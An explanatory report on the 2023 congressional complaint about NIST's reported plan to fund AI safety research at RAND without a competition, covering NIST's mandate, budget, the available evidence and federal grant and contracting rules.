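# The 2023 congressional complaint about NIST's plan to fund AI safety research at RAND

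## Why did NIST need outside AI researchers in late 2023?

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee), three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. They had learned that NIST planned to pay outside organisations for research on AI safety, and they objected that it had neither announced the awards nor invited competing applications. The letter named no recipient. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico article, cited two anonymous sources who said that one of the planned awards was for the RAND Corporation.

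RAND is a nonprofit research organisation based in Santa Monica, California. It grew out of a project for the US Army Air Forces at the end of the Second World War, and it still relies largely on government work, much of it on defence. It would therefore have been normal for a federal agency to pay RAND for research. The lawmakers objected to how NIST was arranging the funding, and they doubted the quality of the research on offer.

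### What NIST does

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, opened in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), a set of slides by the agency's chief AI adviser, gives its mission as promoting American innovation and competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. NIST works out how to measure something well enough that two laboratories get the same answer, then publishes the method for others to use. One example, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), was a standard for DNA profiling. NIST is not a regulator and cannot ban a product or fine a company.

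AI safety suits a measurement agency because anyone who wants to call an AI model safe enough to release needs a test, and the test is of little use if every company runs its own version. NIST also had relevant experience, and companies were used to dealing with it. Its work on recognising speech and speakers goes back to the 1990s, and Bloomberg Government reports that the agency studied bias in face recognition for decades before the technology reached smartphones.

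That record is only partly relevant to AI safety, though. When testers check whether a face-recognition system matches the right photograph, they already know the correct answer. They have no such answer when testing whether a chatbot could help a novice build a biological weapon. Somebody has to decide what would count as help, and checking for it takes expertise in both biology and software.

Before the autumn of 2023, NIST's main AI product was the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that design, deploy or use AI systems. NIST released it in January 2023. Congress had required it in the bipartisan AI Initiative Act, according to the House Science Committee's *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, recorded a message for the launch and eleven months later signed the letter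 criticising NIST's plan.

Khan (2023) wrote in *Statement of Saif Khan* that the framework had "significant buy-in". Khan was a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, testifying to another House committee the day before the letter, so this is the department's assessment of its own work. President Biden's instructions that October are better evidence. He told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and told the White House budget office to draw on it for rules on federal agencies' own use of AI. The framework was voluntary, but these instructions were starting to give it some force. However, it was still a guide to managing risk, and Biden now wanted other things from NIST, including benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.

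### What the executive order required

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. Two of its terms matter for NIST's share of the work. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large general-purpose AI model that is, or could easily be made, very good at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. "Red-teaming" is a structured search for a system's flaws, often by people acting as attackers.

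These were the main tasks that fell to NIST:

| Task | Time allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| Start work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
| Report on ways to label, trace and detect AI-made content | 240 days | 26 June 2024 |
| Write generative-AI companions to the risk framework and to NIST's guidance on secure software | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
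| Launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for testing harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| Issue guidelines for red-teaming and help to provide test environments | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| Draw up a plan for international work on AI standards | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| Write guidelines for judging differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what shared data can reveal about one person | 365 days | 29 October 2024 |

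Biden formally assigned the content report and the international plan to the Commerce Secretary, but Tabassi lists both among NIST's deadlines. Two follow-up papers were due around the start of 2025. NIST also had to produce tools for agencies to manage the risks of their own AI, within 90 days of guidance that the White House budget office had not yet written.

Four of the seven tasks in the table were due on the same day, nine months after the signature. NIST had taken thirteen months to get a single document, the risk framework, from a concept paper in December 2021 to version 1.0.

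Read strictly, the order required NIST only to *launch* the benchmark initiative by July, but NIST had to produce the red-teaming guidelines themselves by then. Companies developing dual-use foundation models needed the guidelines because they had to report to the government how those models did in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until NIST issued the guidance, companies would report whatever relevant testing they had done by their own methods, which would make the results hard to compare.

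Biden's order provided no money for any of this, because only Congress can appropriate funds, and it applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". The order also did not tell NIST to commission outside research for its safety guidelines, although it did direct the Defense Department to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biosecurity. NIST therefore made its own decision to pay outside researchers for AI safety work.

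### Who created the AI Safety Institute

The planned awards were connected with the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new unit at NIST. The six lawmakers wrote that the executive order had established AISI. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, one of the signatories, repeats this.

They were slightly wrong about that. The order set up other bodies, including a White House AI Council and an advisory board on AI safety at Homeland Security, but it gave the job of writing safety guidelines to the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, and not to an institute. Later the same week, while Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain for an international summit on AI safety, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would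 found the institute through NIST to support the duties the order had given the department. The press release's headline begins "At the Direction of President Biden", which indicates that the president was behind the institute, although his order didn't create it. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) traces the institute to the discussions at the summit instead, so people outside Congress were also confused about its origin.

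Announcing an institute does not give a department an appropriation or new posts, yet the plans for this one were large. Khan told Congress that the institute would write the testing guidance, run test environments, house foundational research and remain the government's hub for AI safety after the order's tasks were done. The department had also promised from the first day to "leverage outside expertise".

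### The money and the staff

Press accounts at the time usually gave NIST's budget as about $1.6 billion, which was correct but included money that NIST only passed on to others. In its January 2023 newsletter, NIST (2023) put its funding for the year at $1.627 billion, of which $394.8 million was for earmarks, which members of Congress direct to particular outside projects. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) shows that the remaining $1.23 billion or so was divided between NIST's own buildings ($130 million), programmes that support manufacturers ($212 million) and the laboratories, where the AI work sits ($890.5 million).

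AI received a small share of NIST's laboratory budget. Federal Budget IQ (2023) put NIST's 2023 AI budget at $46.8 million, based on a government-wide survey of research spending. This planning figure covered AI research of every kind, including some robotics and computing. Taken at face value, it was about 5 per cent of the laboratory budget, and safety testing of large language models must have been only a fraction of that.

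NIST could not expect much more funding for AI either. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* (2023) proposed $358.5 million in increases, the largest for manufacturing programmes and building repairs. It sought $20 million and 43 posts for "critical and emerging technologies", and Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) reports that $5 million of this was for AI. NIST sent the request to Congress in March 2023, seven months before Biden signed the order, so the request could not have allowed for the new tasks.

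In December 2023, then, the institute had no appropriation of its own. Four senators asked for $10 million to set it up in January 2024. A month later a group of House members asked for the same amount, and the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024) lists three signatories of the December letter among them: Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren. Whatever those three disliked about the planned awards, they wanted the institute to exist and thought it needed money. (NIST eventually got permission to move up to $10 million out of its existing research funds.)

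NIST had been given unfunded duties before. In budget slides prepared in 2023, before the order, it mentioned a "growing conversation" about activities that Congress had authorised "without direct appropriations", citing the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as the example. Its budget also had to cover building maintenance, with a backlog that Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024) puts at nearly $900 million.

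NIST probably lacked people with the right knowledge, and time to find them, more than it lacked money, since a shortage of money would not easily explain paying outsiders. It had about 3,400 employees, but most of its laboratories work on subjects such as materials, physics and communications. Its AI teams were small even in June 2024, judging by two that Tabassi lists by name. One had a leader and seven other federal employees, the other had a leader and three, and both also had outside associates and students.

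Hiring would have been slow, while an organisation with a team already in place could start at once. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February 2023 that NIST could better track whether its special hiring and pay powers worked, according to Government Executive. Biden's order included measures to speed up the recruitment of AI specialists across the government, but the first joint recruitment round was not due until late January 2024. Anyone hired that way would have had perhaps four or five months before the July deadlines.

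NIST's leaders did not complain publicly about the agency's resources, but some outsiders raised concerns. On the day of the order, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, promised in the agency's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities in Historic Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that it would work with "private and public stakeholders" to carry out its duties. When Government Executive asked whether NIST could handle all of those duties, the press office declined to comment. Heather West, a cybersecurity and privacy specialist at the law firm Venable, told the magazine that the resource constraints would "become very clear at some point". Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group with an interest in seeing this work funded, thought that NIST's budget was very small compared with its responsibilities.

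### Ways of bringing in outsiders

NIST routinely worked with outside researchers. Bloomberg Government counts about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral fellows at the agency, slightly more than its own staff. But paying an outside institution is different from hosting a guest researcher, and federal law allows such payments to take several forms.

*Extramural research* is research that an agency pays outside organisations to do. A *grant* supports a recipient's work for a public purpose, with little involvement from the agency. A *cooperative agreement* does the same, but the agency takes a substantial part in the work. Through a *procurement contract*, the government buys goods or services for its own use under separate competition rules. Under a *cooperative research and development agreement* (CRADA), a federal laboratory and a partner share work, but the laboratory pays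 the partner no money. In January 2023, NIST announced a CRADA with AIM Photonics, a public-private manufacturing institute, to develop a tool for designing faster optical chips.

Because its institute had no budget, NIST sought unpaid cooperation. By the time of the letter, the institute was already forming a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits, which had more than 280 members by June 2024. But the members included companies such as Meta, which build AI models and have a stake in how they are tested. To get work from researchers with no product to defend, NIST would often have to pay, and the form of payment would determine whether it had to tell the public first.

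## What is known about the planned award to RAND, and was it ever made?

NIST does not appear to have published anything about the awards it was planning. Public knowledge of them comes mostly from the lawmakers' letter and from Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, who answered Politico's questions for *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. These are the main events of late 2023, with the people who vouch for each:

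| Date | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | NIST staff tell committee staff that the agency intends to fund AI safety research by two outside groups | Vaughan |
| 17 November | NIST holds a public listening session on the AI Safety Institute and does not mention the awards | Vaughan |
| 11 December | NIST briefs congressional staff and does not mention the awards | Vaughan and the six lawmakers |
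| 14 December | The six lawmakers write to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio | The lawmakers, who released the letter |
| 19 December | Politico reports that RAND is one of the two groups | Two anonymous sources |

Vaughan is the only source for the date of 2 November and the number of groups. As a spokesperson for the man who led the complaint, Vaughan is not a neutral witness, but the core of this account is probably right. Three Democrats also signed the letter, and they would have had little reason to criticise a Democratic administration's agency over the plan unless their own staff had heard of it.

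If the date is right, NIST staff described the plan three days after Biden signed his executive order and in the same week that the Commerce Department announced the institute, which did not yet have a director. NIST had either been talking to the two groups before the order or picked them very quickly, but no public document shows which.

Vaughan told Politico that lawmakers became increasingly concerned when NIST did not mention the awards again. The omission from the listening session is less telling, because an agency may well keep unsettled plans out of a public event. It is harder to explain why NIST did not mention the awards at the staff briefing on 11 December, since it had already told the committee's staff about them. NIST may have been avoiding an awkward subject, or it may have started to reconsider the plan and had nothing definite to report. The second explanation would fit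 what its spokesperson told Politico the following week.

### What the lawmakers asked for

Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, wrote the letter with Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat. The other four signatories led two subcommittees, according to the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, led the Subcommittee on Research and Technology. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, led the Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight. The signatories were the members of Congress responsible for overseeing NIST.

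Riotta (2023), in *Lawmakers Push NIST for Transparency in AI Research Funding*, quotes the lawmakers as finding "no notice of funding opportunity, announced competition, or public posting". A notice of funding opportunity is the public announcement that invites applications for a grant or cooperative agreement and states how the agency will judge them. Without one, a university team that could do the same research, perhaps better, does not know there is money to apply for, and nobody outside the agency has stated criteria against which to check its choice.

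The lawmakers also wrote that the process for the planned awards "differs significantly" from what NIST had told organisations interested in joining the institute's consortium. Those organisations could send NIST a letter of interest until 15 January 2024, Riotta reports. Membership is open to any organisation with relevant expertise, products, data or models to contribute, according to NIST. Each member has to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), so NIST pays it nothing.

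NIST had published a process and a deadline for laboratories willing to work for free, but not for those seeking payment. The contrast is awkward for NIST, though it does not prove that the agency was about to break a rule, because a CRADA and a grant are different legal instruments. Whether it was depends on what the law required for each kind of award.

The lawmakers made only one request, that NIST brief their staff on the institute's process and its use of funds. They did not ask the agency to cancel the awards. They also applauded its work on trustworthy AI and called the agency "rightly viewed as a leader" in the field. The rest of the letter dealt with the quality of AI safety research, which Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* treated as the main concern.

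The letter reads like a warning from lawmakers who liked the agency, which fits with three of them asking for more money for the institute ten weeks later. Perhaps NIST had reassured them by then, or perhaps they had never seen the planned awards as a reason to withhold money.

### How strong is the evidence that RAND was a recipient?

The lawmakers did not name either group, and nobody else has done so on the record. Politico got RAND's name from an AI researcher and from an AI policy professional at a major technology company, and it wrote that both knew about the situation.

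Politico does not explain how either of its two sources knew about the planned award, so the second may not independently confirm the first. Both also described what lawmakers and committee staff thought of RAND, so they may have got their information from people around the committee, possibly from the same person. That would make them better evidence of what the committee believed than of what NIST had decided.

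At least one of them was also critical of RAND. The policy professional complained to Politico about RAND taking government money while also taking money from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A large technology company might also have its own views about who should help the government test AI. But people who leak a decision are usually unhappy with it, and their objections don't make the leak false.

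There is some circumstantial support. In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a recent RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. If RAND was about to receive NIST's money, that would explain why they chose it. However, the report was new and dealt with one of the dangers that Biden's order had singled out, so a staffer looking for an example could easily have chosen it even if RAND had nothing to do with the awards.

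Four people who could have denied the story did not. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was one of the groups, and would not identify the other. Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment. NIST's spokesperson would not say whether the agency's staff had mentioned RAND on 2 November, and RAND's spokesperson did not respond to questions about a partnership. RAND's silence is probably the strongest evidence of the four, because the article was unflattering and RAND could easily have denied the story if it were false. NIST's response is weak evidence, because an agency considering a competition has good reason not to discuss possible winners with a reporter.

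Other reporting adds little. Nextgov's coverage of the letter doesn't mention RAND, and neither does Riotta's article, which appeared on 27 December, eight days after Politico's. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a longer Politico feature from around the end of the year, describes RAND as "in the running to receive a federal grant for AI safety research", but cites no new source. This wording is also weaker than Vaughan's description of a decision to fund two particular groups, since an organisation in the running might not receive the grant.

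On balance, RAND was probably one of the two. The opening of Politico's December article goes further, presenting a planned partnership between NIST and RAND as fact, and the article mentions its anonymous sources only later. News stories are often written this way, but later accounts that repeat only the opening make the award sound much better established than it is.

No public source gives an amount, research topic or duration for either award. The type of award is also unclear. Vaughan spoke of research grants, Politico's opening sentence referred to a "research partnership", and NIST's spokesperson mentioned "cooperative research opportunities", which could mean either a cooperative agreement, which comes with funding, or a CRADA, which does not. Not even an anonymous source has named the second group. NIST later listed several AI safety organisations among its partners, but nothing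 connects any of them to the conversation on 2 November.

### How NIST answered

A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" to support research connected with the institute, and that "no determinations have been made". The spokesperson also said that NIST would carry out its duties under the executive order openly and that it kept its scientific independence in all its work.

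This is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account, in which NIST staff had already said who would get the money. Both could be true if the staff were describing a preference on 2 November, before anybody with the authority to make an award had approved it. "No determinations" would then have been formally accurate all along. Or the agency may have had a firm plan and changed its mind, either during the weeks when it stopped mentioning the awards or once the letter arrived. The word "exploring" suggests that NIST had not got far with a competition by 19 December, which makes a recent change of mind a little more likely. Vaughan, or the staff who told Vaughan about the conversation, may also have mistaken a tentative idea for a decision.

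Either way, the spokesperson's answer addressed the lawmakers' main objection without conceding they were right. If NIST held a competition, RAND would have to apply like everyone else.

That statement to Politico is the fullest public answer NIST gave. Riotta also asked the agency for comment but had received no reply by publication. No written answer to the lawmakers has surfaced, nor has any record that NIST gave them the briefing they wanted. NIST may still have responded, since agencies usually brief committee staff in private and seldom announce it. A refusal would have been more newsworthy, because six senior members of the committee would have had good reason to complain about it.

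On 19 December, the day of Politico's article, NIST also asked the public for help with the same body of work by issuing a request for information on how to write its red-teaming guidelines. Anyone could respond, but respondents would not be paid.

### What happened to the plan

RAND did end up working with NIST as a member of the institute's consortium. It was on the first member list, which NIST (2024) published on 7 February 2024, along with companies such as Palantir and Qualcomm and smaller AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and SaferAI. It was also on a later list from NIST. Since members join through a CRADA, RAND's membership shows a working relationship but does not show that NIST paid it. Membership also does not show whether NIST favoured RAND, because all members joined on the same terms.

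More specifically, slides from March 2026 list RAND as a partner of the institute, which had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2026). It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The slides list RAND under the heading "CRADAs and DTAs", where "DTAs" probably stands for data transfer agreements. Other partners under that heading include the data company Scale AI, Carnegie Mellon University, and METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous capabilities.

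NIST counts the consortium's 290 or more members separately on that slide, so RAND probably has its own agreement with the centre. These partners give NIST access to private benchmarks, the right to share improved versions of them, and proprietary data that help it track how AI is spreading. NIST does not specify on the slide which of these RAND provides or when the arrangement began.

NIST eventually had an agreement with RAND that fits the phrase "research partnership" quite well, but there is no sign that it involved money. If RAND signed it in 2024, it might be what remained of the 2023 plan after NIST removed the payment. If RAND signed it in 2025, under a new administration and after the institute had been renamed, it is probably largely unrelated to that plan. Without a date, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

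NIST's own accounts of its AI work do not mention a research award to RAND. In June 2024 the agency presented its main AI achievements since the start of 2023 to its outside advisers. Tabassi's timeline for that meeting includes workshops, drafts, the request for information and the consortium, but no award for outside safety research. At the same meeting Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, set out a plan for the institute to do fundamental technical research and also "catalyze a robust ecosystem of independent research and evaluation". That could include paying outside researchers, but the plan does not commit the institute to it. Slides like these leave out a great deal, however, and NIST might not have wanted to publicize a planned award that had just drawn a bipartisan complaint.

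Another small clue is *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), which RAND published in September 2024 as a comment on NIST's draft guidance for preventing the misuse of powerful AI models. RAND asked for more specific recommendations on several points, including the level of risk at which developers should act. It states that gifts from its supporters paid for the work, so NIST did not. But agencies do not normally pay for comments on their drafts, and RAND could have written this one with donated money while using NIST's money for a separate project.

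Agencies have to report their awards publicly, so a NIST award to RAND should appear in federal spending records. Web searches for one from late 2023 onwards bring up only awards from other departments. One of these is an order for work on climate change and critical national functions, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency placed in August 2024. It was worth up to about $2.6 million, according to HigherGov, a commercial index of federal awards. HigherGov's *RAND Corporation* profile dates RAND's most recent federal award to 15 June 2026.

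The lack of search results for an award from NIST to RAND is only partial evidence that none was made. Web searches do find at least some of NIST's spending on AI. They turned up a HigherGov entry for a September 2025 contract, worth up to $2.5 million, under which a firm called GBS Solutions supports the agency's work on standards for its AI risk framework. A similar contract with RAND would have had a fair chance of turning up too. But Vaughan said that NIST was planning grants, which the government records separately from procurement contracts, and a web search can also miss database entries. The proper test would be to query USAspending.gov, the government's official database, for every award from NIST to RAND since October 2023.

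Even that query could miss NIST funding for RAND. RAND runs research centres sponsored by the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and other agencies can sometimes buy work from such centres through the sponsor. If NIST had paid RAND that way, the award could appear under the sponsor's name. RAND could also have received part of a NIST award to another recipient, and records of these subawards are less complete. There is no evidence that either happened.

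NIST probably never made the reported award to RAND. Within a week of the letter, the agency was talking about a competition, and the institute had no appropriation of its own at the time. No official document mentioning a payment has come to light in the three years since, although Politico's story gave reporters reason to look for one. A single entry in the official database could still overturn this conclusion, which covers only RAND. The second group could have received its money in full, but we can't search for it by recipient without its name.

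## Did NIST have to announce the awards and hold a competition?

NIST did not necessarily have to do either. No federal statute requires agencies to hold a competition for every research grant, and NIST could have engaged RAND in several ways without a public announcement. But the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, had a stricter policy, and a direct grant to RAND for AI safety research would have been hard to make under that policy.

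The rules depend on the type of award, which NIST never disclosed. These were its main options in late 2023:

| Route | Public notice before the award | Who reviews | Written justification | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competed grant or cooperative agreement | Yes, on Grants.gov, normally for 60 days | At least three experts, a selecting official and a grants officer | Record of the scores and the choice | Several months |
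| Noncompetitive grant or cooperative agreement | None | The same, plus department lawyers | Memorandum citing one of five grounds | Several months, less the notice period |
| Competed contract | Yes, on SAM.gov | Contracting officer and evaluators | Record of the choice | At least 45 days before evaluation, for larger research contracts |
| Sole-source contract | Usually, on SAM.gov | Contracting officer, and senior officials for larger sums | One of seven exceptions, normally published after the award | Weeks to months |
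| Order under an existing contract | Usually none | Contracting officer | Needed to exclude other holders of the contract | Often weeks |
| Order through another agency's research centre | None | NIST and the sponsoring agency | Finding that the order serves the government's interest | Weeks to months |
| CRADA (no payment) | None | NIST and its lawyers | None for the choice of partner | As long as negotiation takes |

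### A grant or a purchase

Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, NIST had to choose the type of award according to the main purpose of the money. It had to use a contract if it wanted something for its own use, and a grant or cooperative agreement if it wanted to support work for the public. Grants and cooperative agreements also require authorisation from Congress, which NIST had and cited in its regular grant notices.

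The planned research could have counted as either work for a public purpose or a service to NIST. If RAND studied how reliably experts can judge whether a chatbot would help a novice make a pathogen, and published the results for anyone to use, the work would serve a public purpose. NIST would be buying a service if RAND wrote the test questions that NIST's own staff would use, or drafted the guidelines due in July. The distinction is less clear for NIST than for most agencies because NIST publishes so much of its work as public guidance.

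The best clue is that Vaughan, the committee chairman's spokesperson, spoke of "research grants" in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, but people use "grant" loosely for any government money.

In the 1977 act, Congress aimed to "maximize competition" for contracts but only to "encourage competition" for grants. A company that loses a contract unfairly can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which can recommend that the agency reopen the competition. The office takes cases about grants only when an agency may have used a grant to avoid the contracting rules, so a university that never heard about a grant has almost no such recourse. Congressional committees are therefore one of the few outside checks on how an agency chooses its grantees.

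### Grants without a competition

The government-wide rules for grants are in part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An agency that awards a grant by competition has to publish a notice with its criteria. According to LegalFix's copy of the rule, before a 2024 revision the agency generally had to give applicants at least 60 days to apply, and could give them fewer than 30 only if its head or a delegate found that exigent circumstances required it. The regulation did not require a competition for every grant, and grants awarded without one did not need a notice.

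The requirement for merit review, an assessment against stated criteria, applied more widely. Under the text printed with the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notices of funding opportunities* (2014), agencies needed it only for competitive awards. By late 2023, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal awarding agency review of merit of proposals* required it for all discretionary awards, meaning those for which the agency chooses the recipient. NIST therefore could not have given RAND a grant without a merit review. But a merit review only establishes whether a proposal is good enough, not whether somebody else would have submitted a better one.

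The department's policy went further. The Department of Commerce's *Grants and Cooperative Agreements Manual* (2021), an internal rulebook that covered NIST, calls for "maximum practicable competition" and reserves noncompetitive awards for "unusual and extraordinary circumstances". For a new project, staff had to rely on at least one of five grounds:

- Only one source. A single responsible applicant can do the work, for instance because it holds proprietary information, has invested substantially in the activity, proposes a unique idea, or is the only organisation known to have the capability.
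- Unusual and compelling urgency. The public interest would be "seriously compromised" unless the agency limits or suspends competition.
- International agreement. A treaty or other agreement with a foreign government or international organisation rules out competition.
- National security. The Commerce Secretary determines in writing that disclosing the support would compromise national security.
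- Public interest. The head of the agency (here NIST's director) or a delegate determines in writing that a competition would not be in the public interest in that case. The manual's example is a pilot project.

NIST would have struggled to justify calling RAND the only source. It planned to fund two groups, so it would have had to show that they were doing quite different projects. It would have been easier to argue that RAND had a "unique idea", since most research proposals contain something that their authors consider unique. To claim that nobody else had the capability, a NIST programme officer would have had to explain how they knew, for example because they had contacted other likely candidates. RAND had already studied AI and biological weapons, but NIST could count that work as an investment only if RAND had put in its own resources, not just previous federal awards.

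There is no sign of a treaty that would have prevented a competition, or of a written security finding by Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary. Urgency is a more plausible reason to skip a competition, because President Biden had given NIST nine months to write its testing guidelines. The public interest ground looks even easier to justify, because the manual requires only a "rational basis" and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, could have described the awards as a pilot for the new institute's research programme.

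Releasing the money required more than Locascio's signature. At least three qualified reviewers had to assess the application, although all of them could be federal employees and some could come from the office that wanted to make the award. Department lawyers normally checked every noncompetitive application, but competed ones only above $250,000. A grants officer then had to accept the justification. Shortly before approving any award, competed or not, the grants office passed the details to the department's legislative staff, who notified Congress. The public does not see the records these steps create.

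Only the grants officer could commit the money. Until that officer had notified the winner, other employees could not tell an applicant, even informally, that it would receive an award. NIST's statement that "no determinations have been made" was therefore formally correct, unless a grants officer had already signed an award. The rule did not stop NIST's staff from telling Congress what they intended.

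The manual also allows a new noncompetitive award only when the application falls outside the scope of any published competitive notice. If it falls within one, staff must hold it for the next competition or return it. This condition could have ruled out a noncompetitive award to RAND, because NIST had a very broad notice open in November 2023.

### The notice that was already open

NIST runs a general research grant programme that takes applications all year. The edition current at the time, *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs* (2023), was dated 14 April 2023. HigherGov lists a closing date of 6 March 2024 and 300 expected awards. The next edition was dated 4 March 2024 (NIST, 2024), and another followed in May 2025 (NIST, 2025). Any university, company or nonprofit could therefore have applied to NIST for research money during the weeks when lawmakers were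 worrying about the two planned awards.

Several of the twelve programmes in the 2023 notice mentioned AI, often for narrow uses such as factory robots, but two were broad enough to be relevant to AI safety research. The Information Technology Laboratory wanted foundational research on measuring aspects of trustworthy AI, including safety, security and resilience. It expected to pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year per project, for up to five years. The Associate Director for Laboratory Programs also included AI and could pay up to $5 million a year.

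Neither programme's description mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, and NIST wrote the notice six months before Biden signed the executive order. Still, a study of how to measure whether an AI model is safe fits the first programme's description on any ordinary reading, though a paper on AI policy might not.

To see how the process works, imagine that RAND had applied to the Information Technology Laboratory for $400,000 a year to test how consistently biologists rate the danger of a chatbot's answers. RAND would have submitted a budget, a plan for managing its data, details of the researchers' other funding and a project narrative of up to 25 pages. NIST staff would have checked that the application was eligible, complete and relevant. At least three knowledgeable reviewers would then have scored it separately, out of 30. Here are invented scores for RAND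 and for a less well-known university team with a better experimental design:

| Criterion | Maximum | RAND | University team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical quality and intellectual merit | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Potential impact of the results | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Capability to perform the work | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Match of budget to the work | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 23 | 24 |

RAND gets full marks for capability because of its experience and facilities, but capability is only a sixth of the total score. The university team wins on the quality of its plan. In judging the plan, reviewers also consider whether the applicant has a reasonable way to tell if the project succeeded. The selecting official, normally the laboratory's director or a division chief, considers the scores, the project's relevance and the money available, but doesn't have to follow the scores mechanically. A NIST grants officer makes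 the final decision.

In practice, RAND might have faced few rivals in this competition. NIST considers applications as they arrive, so it could have considered RAND's in a month when it received no similar proposal. The university team could have applied in February and found that the money was gone. NIST would still have met the requirement to publish a notice and its criteria.

NIST probably did not mean to use this notice, since its spokesperson could have pointed Politico to it but instead described the agency as "exploring options for a competitive process". If NIST did mean to use it, by encouraging the two groups to apply, the lawmakers were technically wrong to say there was no notice of funding opportunity. Their complaint would still have been reasonable, because nobody reading the notice could have guessed that NIST was planning AI safety research for a new institute, let alone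 that it had two recipients in mind.

If NIST was planning a direct grant, the open notice was a serious obstacle. If RAND's project was research on measuring AI safety, it fell within the notice, and department policy required RAND to apply through it like anyone else. If RAND was instead going to do a job for NIST, such as drafting guidelines or running tests, NIST should not have used a grant. In both the 2023 and 2024 editions, NIST warns that a grant "is not the correct funding vehicle" when the main purpose is to provide products or services for the government's direct use.

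NIST could award a direct grant only for work that served the public, was not mainly a service to NIST, and fell outside a notice covering most of what the agency does. Policy research might have qualified. The department could also have waived its own policy, since the manual provides for waivers and deviations. Without a waiver, though, a *research grant* with no competition, as Vaughan described, was the hardest of NIST's options to justify.

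### Contracts, orders and other agencies' centres

If NIST was buying a service, the Federal Acquisition Regulation applied. It requires full and open competition, with seven exceptions. Five resemble the Commerce Department's grounds for noncompetitive grants, and another covers purchases that a statute authorises or requires an agency to make from a particular source. The remaining exception, which could have suited RAND well, lets an agency contract directly with a nonprofit institution to establish or maintain an essential research capability.

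A contract awarded to RAND without a competition would probably have been more visible to the public than a direct grant. For a sole-source contract above $25,000, an agency usually has to announce its intention on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, so that rivals can come forward. The contracting officer also has to write a justification, which needed a more senior official's approval above $750,000 in 2023, and the agency normally has to publish it within 14 days of the award. Under the regulation, an agency can't skip a competition because it failed to plan ahead or because its money is about to expire.

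Advertising a competed contract could have taken slightly less time than advertising a competed grant. For research contracts worth more than $250,000, an agency generally has to leave at least 45 days between publishing its notice and the deadline for proposals.

An agency can move much faster by placing an order under an existing contract. Agencies sign umbrella contracts with several suppliers, which then compete for individual jobs. The agency usually does not have to advertise each job publicly, but it generally has to give every supplier on the contract a fair chance to win it. It is unclear whether NIST had access to a suitable contract that included RAND.

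NIST could also have funded the work without public notice or competition by going through the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which sponsor federally funded research and development centres at RAND. Under the Economy Act, an agency can order work from another agency and pay the cost. NIST would have sent the money to the sponsor, which would have assigned the project to its centre at RAND. NIST would first have had to find in writing that this served the government's interest, and that it could not get the work as conveniently or cheaply by contracting directly. The sponsor would also have had to agree that the project suited its centre, as Homeland Security probably would have for a study of AI and biological weapons.

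The manual also describes a less familiar option, the joint project agreement. The department can use it for projects of mutual interest with nonprofit, research or public organisations "on an equitable basis", which in practice means that the partners share the costs fairly. The manual's short entry on these agreements requires staff to consult the department's lawyers and does not mention a public notice. The phrases "research partnership" and "collaborative research" in Politico's story would fit such an agreement, but they are the only reason to suspect NIST had one in mind.

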